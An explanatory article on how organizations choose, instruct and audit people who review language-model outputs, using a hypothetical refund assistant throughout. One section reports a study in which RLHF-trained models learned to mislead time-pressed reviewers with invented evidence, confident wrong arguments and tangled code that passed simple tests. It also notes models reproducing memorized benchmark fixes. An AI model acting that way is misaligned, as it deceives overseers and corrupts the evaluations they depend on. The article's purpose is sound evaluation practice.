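# Human review of language model outputs: choosing, instructing and auditing reviewers

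## What is human review of model outputs, and how is it done now?

In human review of model outputs, people read what a language model has produced and record a judgment on it, so that an organization can measure how well the system works. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies now build them into products that answer customers, transcribe medical consultations and write software. People review the output because it varies from one run to the next and because simple tests cannot measure many of the qualities that matter, such as whether an explanation was clear or a refusal was fair. Research papers usually call these reviewers annotators or raters.

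Human reviewers try to learn how a system goes wrong and how often. Their work differs from approval at run time, where an employee must click before the system acts, to stop individual bad actions. Surveys tend not to distinguish between the two.

### A refund assistant and its reviewers

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support assistant that handles refunds. The assistant can look up an order, check the refund policy, issue a refund or pass the customer to an employee, and it has 5,000 conversations a week. The shop's two reviewers each have four hours a week for reading, and one conversation takes about four minutes. In their combined eight hours they can review 120 conversations, or 2.4% of the week's total, which leaves 4,880 unread.

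A reviewer opens a trace, the full record of one interaction, including the messages, the tool calls (requests the assistant sends to other software, such as the order database) and their results. She then records a label, such as pass or fail, using a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. One criterion might be that the assistant must confirm the customer's identity before it discusses an order.

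A trace can mislead a reviewer who reads only the messages. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, January 2026) distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the interaction ends. Its example is a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation. The refund assistant can fail in the same way. If it is courteous but never issues the refund, a reviewer who reads only the conversation will pass it.

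### What the labels are for

People read traces for three purposes, and a batch of reviews that suits one of them can be nearly useless for another.

Most advice to product teams starts with discovering what goes wrong. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers and product managers, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar recommend error analysis, which means reading traces, writing free-text notes on whatever looks wrong, and then grouping the notes into kinds of failure. They suggest starting with about 100 varied traces and adding more for as long as new ones reveal new problems. The shop's reviewers could finish a first pass in a week. They might find that the assistant applies the policy correctly but asks customers with damaged goods the same questions twice, a fault nobody would have thought to list in advance.

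Once reviewers have identified a type of failure, they can measure how often it occurs. Suppose the shop's assistant sometimes refunds purchases after the return period has ended. The reviewers read a random sample of 120 of the week's 5,000 conversations and find the fault in six, or 5%. This suggests roughly 250 such conversations that week, with a wide margin of error. The reviewers can apply the 5% to all 5,000 conversations only because the sample was random. If they had picked out conversations with angry customers, the estimate would apply only to conversations of that kind.

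The remaining purpose is to supply reference labels, which engineers treat as correct when they score something else against them. They usually score an automated judge, a language model they have prompted to label another system's outputs. A judge could label all 5,000 conversations, but the shop has no reason to trust its labels until someone has compared them with a person's. Husain and Shankar advise 100 to 200 labeled examples for each kind of failure, with a good supply of both passes and fails. The random sample above would contribute 114 passes and six fails. That gives a fair estimate of the failure rate, but six fails are too few to test well whether a judge can recognize the failure. With eight hours a week, the shop has to decide which of these purposes to spend them on.

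### Code, automated judges and people

Much of the checking needs no reader. Anthropic sorts the available methods into code, automated judges and people, and for the refund assistant the comparison comes out roughly like this:

| Method | A question that suits it | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Does the payment system show a refund of the right amount? | Fast, cheap, gives the same answer every time | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; misses nuance |
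| Automated judge | Did the assistant explain its decision clearly? | Copes with free text and large volumes | Varies between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
| Reviewer | Was it reasonable to refuse this customer? | Matches the judgment of expert users; can calibrate a judge | Slow and expensive; often requires experts |

The engineers give their own example of a refund case, in which an agent must deal with a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is closed, the refund went through, the agent verified the customer's identity and the conversation took no more than ten turns. An automated judge uses a rubric to decide whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution and kept to the policy it had looked up. No person grades the individual conversation. Anthropic generally advises using code where possible, automated judges where necessary,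 and people sparingly, as a further check. Husain and Shankar agree about using code, since nobody needs to label examples of a condition that a program can test directly.

Anthropic distinguishes two forms of human review. In manual transcript review, team members read a sample of conversations every week to develop a feel for what goes wrong. In systematic human studies, trained raters grade outputs under a fixed procedure. Transcript review is good for discovering problems but rarely produces a number worth quoting. Systematic studies do produce such numbers, but they take time and money, and Anthropic would reserve them for calibrating judges and for subjective outputs where human consensus is the standard.

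In one article, Anthropic's engineers list "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human graders, but they also mention reviewer fatigue, patchy coverage and raters who disagree. The phrase therefore describes human review at its best, and how close ordinary practice comes to that has to be measured.

### What product teams report

Companies seldom publish their review procedures, and the evidence comes mostly from surveys and interviews. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of those whose agents were in use or on trial, 74% said they evaluated with a human in the loop, 52% with an automated judge and 42% with rules written in code. Respondents could choose several answers, and 39% combined human checks with an automated judge.

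The 2025 figures come from only 31 respondents, so the sampling error on the 74% is about 15 percentage points either way. The respondents probably also lean towards the researchers' own professional networks. The category includes domain experts who validate test answers during development, but also engineers who approve an agent's proposed action before it runs, which is not review as measurement. Because the question allowed several answers, it shows that 74% use human evaluation, but does not support the abstract's statement that they "depend primarily on" it.

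LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, found a similar pattern in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey, where 59.8% reported human review and 53.3% reported automated judges. Together, the two surveys make it fairly safe to say that human checking is common and that automated judges have supplemented it without replacing it.

They don't show how carefully people check. In their interviews, Pan and colleagues found that 15 of 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring. All the teams that used automated judges also used human review. Some sent the outputs on which the judge was least confident to experts and spot-checked a random share of the rest. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners and found practices ranging from organized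 evaluation to the "vibe check", a quick read to form an overall impression.

### What researchers report

Human review can be studied more closely in academic papers, because they have to describe their methods. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed such study. It examines how computational linguistics researchers conduct and document human evaluation of long-form text such as summaries, dialogue and stories.

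The team began with all 9,172 papers from the field's main conferences between 2023 and 2025. A keyword search cut these to 8,408. Three language models then voted on each paper, which left 3,620 on long-form generation. Of these, 1,891 also used human evaluation, a share that has been falling. The team drew 356 of the 1,891 from 2024 and 2025 to read by hand, excluded 72 that did not qualify, and coded the remaining 284 in full.

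The coders answered 37 questions about each paper. Twenty of these formed the core list of what a reader needs to repeat the evaluation or judge its worth. Four concern the task (what reviewers assessed, and under what guidelines), nine the design (how many reviewers, how many outputs, what pay, what quality procedures) and seven the analysis (how far reviewers agreed, how the authors settled disagreements, what limitations they saw). Not every item applies to every study, and Mei and colleagues would expect most papers to report 15 or 16 of the 20.

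The median paper reported seven. Only five papers got past 13.

| Item | Share of the 284 papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that reviewers assessed | 98% |
| Number of outputs labeled | 85% |
| Number of reviewers | 77% |
| Guidelines, or a description of them | 52% |
| Reasons for assessing those qualities | 52% |
| A figure for agreement between reviewers | 46% |
| Method of settling disagreements | about 30% |
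| Any procedure to ensure label quality | 22% |
| Standard errors or confidence intervals | about 10% |
| A power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

Among papers that gave the numbers, three reviewers was the most common arrangement (32%), followed by two (20%). The median sample was 170 outputs, with a range of 10 to 23,040. Mei and colleagues found strong habits here but hardly any reasons for them, so a team that copies the typical paper is following a convention. If the shop did this, three people would each read the same 170 conversations, and those 510 reviews would take more than four weeks of its capacity.

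The zero in the last row deserves some explanation. A power analysis is a calculation, made before anyone collects data, of how many outputs reviewers must label to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Say the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions and hopes to cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%. By the usual conventions it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change, which correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of conversations needed for each version is approximately

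n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With failure rates of 0.10 and 0.05, this gives about 430 conversations for the old instructions and 430 for the new, which would take the reviewers seven weeks. With 170 for each version, they would detect the improvement only about four times in ten. Halving the failure rate is a large effect, and many published comparisons depend on smaller ones.

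These figures describe what papers report, which may differ from what researchers do. Some reviewers may well have worked from careful guidelines that were never published, so actual practice could be better than the 52% suggests. However, a paper was given credit for any information on an item, however little, so fewer than 52% gave guidelines a reader could follow. None of the 284 papers reported a power analysis, and that probably does reflect practice, because researchers who have calculated a sample size have every reason to mention it.

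The coding was itself human review, and its reliability was ordinary. On five trial papers, the three junior coders matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement after subtracting what chance would produce) of 0.51. In a passage describing their own study as a model of good reporting, Mei and colleagues instead give 73% and 0.54 for the same kind of question. The median of seven out of 20 would still be low after allowing for an error of that size, but the individual percentages are best read as approximate. The coders also recorded only the first evaluation in each paper, so a better-documented later one would not have counted.

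A larger audit of the same conferences, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), had broadly similar results. The team used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, after checking its extractions against a set that people had coded. They found reviewer training reported in 18.7% of tasks and guidelines in 34.1%. The guidelines figure is lower than the 52% above, most likely because they looked for released guidelines, while Mei and colleagues also accepted a description. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that a practice may have been used even if the paper doesn't mention it.

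Both audits cover a single research community, whose reviewers are often students recruited for a single study. The audits don't show whether a company with permanent support staff would do better or worse. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that researchers document human labels less fully when evaluating a model than when building a dataset, and that this gap persisted through all eight years.

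## When does a human label count as ground truth?

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where since the 1960s it has meant a measurement taken at the site itself rather than an interpretation of data gathered from a distance. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) points out that in machine learning the term now covers almost any label that a team treats as correct. But a reviewer who marks a refund conversation as a fail has usually formed a view from reading it, without measuring anything. The question the team asked her determines whether that view can be wrong and what would show it.

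### Four things a label can stand for

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to refund a cracked glass kettle and attaches a photograph. The assistant refuses, saying that she bought the kettle 40 days ago, that the return period is 30 days, and that the crack looks like damage from a fall. A reviewer's label for this conversation could mean any of four different things.

A reviewer could record a checkable fact, such as whether the customer bought the kettle 40 days ago. The order database settles that. If the reviewer marks the date as right and the order is 20 days old, her label is wrong, even if ten colleagues agree with her. Someone must first choose a definition, such as whether the period runs from purchase or from delivery, and that choice can change many labels at once. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a catalog of fresh impact craters on Mars. Its compilers counted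 a crater as fresh only if they had images from both before and after the impact, so they probably listed some recent craters as not fresh.

A label can also record an expert's professional judgment, such as whether the crack came from a fall or from a fault in the glass. No database holds the answer, so the shop would ask someone who has handled thousands of returns, and her opinion may be the best measurement available. The label is wrong if she overlooked something in the photograph, if other competent specialists would reject her reasoning on the same evidence, or if later evidence contradicts her, such as a recall of the model by the manufacturer. Högberg and colleagues argue against treating experts as oracles or neutral sensors, as developers tend to do, because medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings of the same image.

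An expert's label can also lose its meaning when other people reuse it. The labels in a widely used mushroom dataset come from a field guide, but the dataset groups species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. This is sensible for anyone picking mushrooms, but some of the "poisonous" labels may well be false as statements about toxicity. The dataset doesn't record which species were unknown, so nobody can use it to tell which labels are false.

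If the team asks a reviewer whether the assistant followed the returns policy, her label is a judgment about compliance with a written rule. The label is wrong if she misreads the rule or mistakes the facts of the case. Under a 30-day limit, refusing a refund on day 40 complies with the policy, even if the reviewer thinks the limit is harsh and would have granted the refund. If the policy has no clause on faults that appear after 30 days, neither pass nor fail is correct until someone with authority over the policy decides how to treat them.

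A team that collects factual labels and later converts them into policy labels will count more violations than its own reviewers would. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Balagopalan and colleagues framed the same task in two ways, asking whether an outfit matched a description and whether it broke a dress code containing that description. People were less willing to find a violation than to find the features that constituted it.

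Finally, a reviewer may state a preference, such as which of two replies she would rather have received. This label is wrong only if it misreports her preference, because she clicked the wrong button or mixed up the replies. A colleague who prefers the other reply doesn't contradict her. The serious mistakes come later, when a team presents her preference as somebody else's. Researchers who tuned a version of GPT-3 to the preferences of 40 contractors warned that these people were "clearly not representative" of everyone the model would affect, as Högberg and colleagues recall.

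Teams easily switch from one sense of "ground truth" to another without noticing. If the shop's reviewers rate how pleased they would be with each reply, and the manager then reports that the assistant handles 95% of refunds correctly, she is treating the reviewers' preferences as evidence that the assistant followed the refund policy.

### One correct label or several

When reviewers label the same output differently, researchers usually reduce the labels to one. Mei and colleagues found that, among papers that explained how they settled disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% used an average of the labels and 17% used a consensus reached by the reviewers.

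There is a good statistical case for voting. Suppose each reviewer labels a conversation correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three reviewers is then correct with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

and the majority of nine with probability 0.98. There are practical reasons too. Paid online workers sometimes answer carelessly, and extra labels expose them. The assistant also has to do one thing in the end, so someone has to decide whether refusing the kettle refund was acceptable.

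The calculation assumes that a correct answer exists. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts this for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but denies it for much of language. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is okay and answers, "I'm just mad at my agent," it is unclear whether that means yes or no. Plank distinguishes errors, such as lapses of attention, from what she calls human label variation, the differences that remain when everyone has done their best. She cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

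Majority voting can hide disagreement among competent reviewers. Suppose 60% of them would call a refusal fair and 40% would call it unfair. If 101 of them voted, the majority would choose "fair" about 98% of the time. The label would look extremely secure, but it would not record the minority view.

Fleisig and colleagues are concerned about whose judgments are lost in this way. A reviewer whose labels are far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, and they argue that practitioners go on to treat her as prejudiced. She may instead know more than the others. In the shop, she might be the only one who recognizes that a customer's phrase is a harmless idiom and not an insult. They cite research in which majority labels matched the judgments of white annotators disproportionately often. Disagreement also extends beyond matters of taste, since people labeling images disagree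 over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

Researchers who treat such variation as information call their approach perspectivism. A recent example, *Whose Values?* (2025), studies the values people express in social media posts and argues that no single label for them would be acceptable to everyone.

Defenders of the single label argue, with some force, that if any disagreement might be information, a team will struggle to catch careless reviewers. Plank lists separating errors from signal as an unsolved problem, and Fleisig and colleagues concede that perspectivist methods will see limited use until someone finds other ways to protect data quality. They suggest including items so clear that no reasonable person could disagree, and repeating some items to check whether reviewers agree with themselves. Both checks would expose a careless reviewer, but neither can show whether one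 odd label from a careful reviewer is a mistake or useful information. The reviewer's background doesn't settle it either. In one study of hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues cite, gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did not predict disagreement well.

Perspectivists can answer the practical point about single decisions. Even if a system must produce one output, its evaluators can compare it with the whole spread of human labels. One measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the share of reviewers who chose label x, and q(x) is the probability that an automated judge gives it, the divergence is

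D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

and it is zero when the two match exactly. Say six of ten reviewers pass a conversation and four fail it. One judge puts the probability of a pass at 95%, another at 65%. Both agree with the majority, so a test against the majority label scores them equally. Their divergences are 0.56 and 0.005, which correctly marks the first judge as far too confident. The price is ten labels for one conversation. At four minutes each, the shop could treat only 12 conversations a week in this way. Plank found that even among papers proposing methods to learn from variation, most still tested against a single label.

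Most of this dispute goes away if the team first decides what its labels stand for. A checkable fact has one correct label, so a disagreement means that someone has made a mistake or read the question differently. Policy compliance should also have one correct label, but disagreement often reveals unclear or missing wording, which the policy's owner can fix. For expert judgments, it makes sense to record dissent alongside the decision, because disagreement among specialists is a fair sign of real uncertainty. For preferences, the range of answers is the result, and an average can fail to match any actual customer's view. Even then, some answers are unreasonable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which could reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat".

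Högberg and colleagues take the more radical position that people construct every ground truth, including those that come from instruments. One of their examples is a program that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers regrouped the same pixels into five broader types, a newly trained program reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for, and planners choosing a landing site might need all 14. Högberg and colleagues argue that no amount of data could remove this dependence on human choices. They are convincing that people choose the question, but less convincing that people also construct the answers. Once the planners have settled on five types, a label that puts a pixel in the wrong one is an error. For the shop, this means that a failure rate is hard to interpret without the definition of failure used to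 measure it.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

Voting improves labels only to the extent that reviewers make different mistakes. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 found that readers erred in the same direction. The models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current systems. But the mistakes were the readers', and there is little reason to think that readers have changed.

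Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, another for a cautious and uncertain one. Crowdworkers then marked each output for several kinds of error, with permission to look facts up. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 outputs carefully themselves. Leaving out outputs in which the model refused to answer, the rates of factual error were as follows:

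| Style of output | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught at most about a tenth of the errors in the assertive outputs, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. Ranking the three styles by the crowdworkers' labels would have put the least accurate style first.

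The researchers acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. The 300 outputs were also split over five styles, leaving only about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is far too large to be due to chance.

People seem to form an overall impression of a response and let it influence their answers to specific questions. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues planted responses that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain the crowdworkers' mistakes well. But they also marked the planted responses down for factual accuracy, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Lack of time probably contributed. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, and at the reported median of over £13 an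 hour, that means they spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

The next question is what happens when developers train a model on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they collect people's ratings, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and adjust the language model until it scores well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small models before and after this training. For reading comprehension, 35 experienced readers each had three minutes per question to decide whether the model had chosen the right one of two answers, with its argument and the source passage in front of them. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit. The table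 gives the share of wrong outputs that the reviewers approved:

| Task and source of the training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly improved at the tasks. In the first reading condition, the reviewers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The reviewers had not become less diligent, since they used the full three minutes on both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models invented more plausible evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a student was likely to try. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead,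 it misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed training signal was responsible.

The reading task was demanding, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, the training signal was a stand-in for human ratings, chosen because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when reviewers are hurried, but it doesn't estimate how trained staff with enough time would perform.

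The shop's reviewers have four minutes per conversation. If its engineers repeatedly rewrite the assistant's instructions and always keep the version with the most passes, they are selecting for whatever persuades a reader in four minutes. Some of that will be better service, but the engineers can't tell how much from the pass rate alone.

### When the answer key is wrong

Confident prose doesn't sway a software test as it can a human reviewer. But people write the tests and decide whether they are fair, so a test result can reflect a human mistake. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault or missing feature and must change the code, and tests then check whether it succeeded. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after human developers had screened the problems, and AI companies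 soon routinely quoted their scores on it.

OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI staff audited 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict, for example requiring a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. Developers meant the tests to establish a fact, whether the code works, but these tests measured compliance with requirements that the solver had never seen.

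The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems the auditors picked, which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Broken tests are more common among problems that a capable model keeps failing, so the rate can't be extended to the whole set. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because some of the other problems may also be broken. Reviewing failures reveals tests that reject good work, but tests that accept bad work let the model pass, so most of those problems were left out of the audit.

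OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some problems, presumably from training data. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because unfair tests lower them while memorized answers raise them. A model that has memorized the fix can also use the function name that the problem description omits, so it can pass a test that a model without the memorized fix would fail.

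OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The share of its 731 public tasks that the best models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, judged roughly 30% of the tasks to be flawed, and withdrew its recommendation, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI sells models that compete on these tests, so it has an interest in showing that failures are due to flawed tests. But its audits also discredited a benchmark it had published and another it had endorsed.

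Labels can be wrong even in mathematics, where correct ones should be easiest to find. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems with definite answers, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. According to the paper that introduced it, second reviews of the problems found errors. A definite answer makes it possible to prove that a label is wrong, but someone still has to check.

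### What raises a label's standing

A label deserves more trust if a second person can see the evidence for it. For the kettle, the reviewer could note the order date from the database and the policy clause she applied. The evidence should come from outside the output she is judging, since Wen and colleagues' models were good at supplying convincing evidence of their own. Plank also reports that, in a dataset she helped to build, annotators' flags on items they felt unsure about proved valuable for evaluation. If writing notes adds a minute to each conversation, the shop's weekly total falls from 120 conversations to 96, so it might reserve notes for the labels it will use as a reference.

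The label should also survive an independent check, and independence is harder to get than a second opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for automated judges. He ran nine models from seven families on 1,000 items, each of which already had labels from 100 people, and counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the human majority. He then estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth, using the formula

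n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. Some of those errors may be defensible minority readings, because Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. Even so, nine models in agreement are much weaker confirmation than they appear to be.

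The formula also applies to people. If the shop's two reviewers learned the job from the same colleague and their errors correlate at 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.33 independent reviewers. Cohen's kappa won't show this problem, because it measures agreement, and reviewers who make the same mistake agree. A second review is more useful if its errors tend to differ from those of the first. For example, the second reviewer could start from the payment record instead of the conversation, or work without a time limit.

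Finally, the team must be able to correct the label. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. A team can shorten that delay by naming a person who owns the reference labels, letting anyone challenge one, and numbering each version so that engineers can recalculate old scores after a change. It should also keep the original individual labels, as Fleisig and colleagues recommend. Without them, it will be unable to undo an early decision, like the makers of the mushroom dataset. Högberg and colleagues would also have teams build several sets of labels under different definitions and compare the results. They admit that this costs more, but argue that teams should weigh the expense against the harm of trusting an inflated score.

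The choice of which labels to re-examine can introduce its own bias. Suppose an automated judge's labels differ from 12 of the shop's 120 reference labels, and the reviewers re-examine only those 12. Every correction will bring the reference labels closer to the judge's, while any mistakes the judge and the reviewers share will remain among the other 108. If the reviewers also re-examine a random dozen of those 108, they have some chance of finding such mistakes.

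## Who should the reviewers be?

The same reviewer can label one question about an output well and another poorly. A customer knows whether she understood the assistant's explanation, but she probably doesn't know whether the shop's returns policy entitled her to a refund. The shop's returns specialist can judge that, but she knows the policy so well that she can no longer tell whether the explanation would make sense to anyone else.

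Organizations mostly draw their reviewers from five pools. For the refund assistant, they compare roughly as follows:

| Pool | Can judge | Cannot judge well |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as a returns specialist | Whether a decision was right, including exceptions and unusual cases | Whether a newcomer would follow the explanation |
| Product team | Failed tool calls, missing features, replies that fall short of what the product promises | Specialist questions; the team's own work |
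| Trained contractors | Large volumes of narrow questions with written criteria | Anything the criteria leave out |
| Crowd workers, hired online for small tasks | Plain language, first impressions, the range of opinion among many people | Errors that take background knowledge to notice |
| Users | Whether the assistant solved their problem | Errors they can't see, or that benefit them |

The last entry matters for refunds because a customer who receives money she wasn't owed has no reason to complain. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation that reviews research on data labelers, Beck (2025) concludes that no type of reviewer is ideal and that systematic comparisons are lacking. Existing comparisons usually cover two pools of reviewers on a single task, and "expert" can mean anyone from a psychiatrist to an undergraduate.

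### What the comparisons found

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) compared experts with crowd workers on six labeling tasks of 200 to 300 documents each. On all six, the experts agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did. In one task, which involved sorting the utterances in customer-service conversations by intent, such as a question, a command or a complaint, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.61 among the three experts and 0.23 among the three crowd workers.

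However, everyone in this comparison was a research assistant. The "experts" were undergraduates who had helped to write the guidelines over several rounds of labeling and discussion, while the "crowd workers" received only the finished text. The study therefore measured the effect of helping to write the guidelines, not the effect of professional knowledge. Three people who have discussed the hard cases together may also agree because they share an interpretation that the guidelines don't state.

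The choice of reviewers also affected how good the language models looked. On the intent task, most models agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models and the crowd workers made the same mistakes. If so, a team that used the crowd's labels as its reference would have overestimated the accuracy of its automated judge. Mixing crowd labels into the expert ones quickly changed the measured agreement on the intent task, but hardly affected it on a task that involved sorting business proposals into categories.

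*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of professional training. The study covered chatbot replies to people who had posted about their distress on Reddit. One behavior it measured was endorsement, in which the chatbot adopts the person's own account of who is to blame. Two raters from a university counseling program labeled 60 replies, and 94 American adults labeled the same pool with a simplified version of the rubric, about three to each reply. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that both trained raters had marked. They found no endorsement in 86% of the cases where the trained raters saw none.

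The lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful whether the chatbot had been told to act as a friend or a therapist, although it endorsed more when told to act as a friend. If the developers had asked only which reply people liked, they would have missed this difference.

The sample is small, and the 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters were also not very consistent on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing. The lay raters judged replies to strangers, so the study doesn't show what people in distress would notice in replies to themselves.

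Reviewers can appear to lack skill when the problem is a lack of evidence. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) hired workers through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, to read messages written by AI agents. The workers marked whether each message leaked private information and whether it omitted something the task required. On 30 test items with two messages each, the workers' majority labels agreed with the researchers' labels with a kappa of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. With only 60 messages, either figure could easily be off by 0.2.

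The workers saw the two messages but not the agent's tool results or stored memories. They had little way to know that a detail was missing from one message unless the other included it. A privacy lawyer shown the same two messages might have done little better. Before the shop replaces a reviewer who misses wrong refunds, it should check whether she can see the order record.

Individual crowd workers tend to be unreliable. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five ratings per response. The average agreement between one worker and the mean of the others was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The study included attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the researchers suspect limited knowledge or too little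 time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with human coders on texts from 14 papers. The crowd's average alpha with the coders was 0.20 and the models' was 0.33, but in three of the papers the crowd agreed with the coders more than the models did. A single crowd worker's label is therefore a poor reference, though this evidence doesn't justify ruling out crowd workers for every task.

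### One expert with the final word

On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", who listens to colleagues but decides what counts as good. The expert might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a contract analysis tool. Having one decision-maker settles disagreements over labels and keeps them from stalling the team. Husain and Shankar also say that if a company seems to need five specialists to judge one interaction, its product's scope may be too broad.

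Husain and Shankar also argue against outsourcing error analysis. People who read failures learn how to improve the product, and a contractor who returns only labels doesn't pass on most of that learning. An expert also knows things about users that she could not fully write down for an outsider. Husain and Shankar make exceptions for mechanical tasks such as spotting phone numbers, for work like translation that needs no knowledge of the product, and for outside specialists hired to act as a company's own experts. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate medical content.

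Husain and Shankar base their guidance, which they call "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", on experience rather than measurements. The results from Cheng and colleagues give some indirect support to the argument against outsourcing, because the people who only received the guidelines agreed much less. A company could reduce this disagreement by having its contractors help write the rules, but it would lose much of the saving from outsourcing.

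When a single expert does all the reviewing, nobody measures her mistakes. Suppose the shop's returns specialist thinks the 30-day return period starts on delivery, when the policy says it starts on purchase. She will pass every refund the assistant wrongly issues in the extra days. Her labels will be consistent and the weekly failure rate will look stable. If she relabels her old conversations, she will get the same answers, so only a second reviewer is likely to find the error.

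Experts may also disagree for reasons that the rules can't settle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses on mental health. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they used different clinical frameworks, including different views on how directive a chatbot should be. A company that appointed only one of them would have seen no disagreement in its safety record, but the record would have depended on which one it chose.

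Other clinicians have agreed far better. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated how chatbots handled suicide risk reached an agreement of about 0.77. The rubrics and measures differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that experts can agree well even on suicide, and that a company can't tell how well its own experts agree until at least two of them have labeled the same cases.

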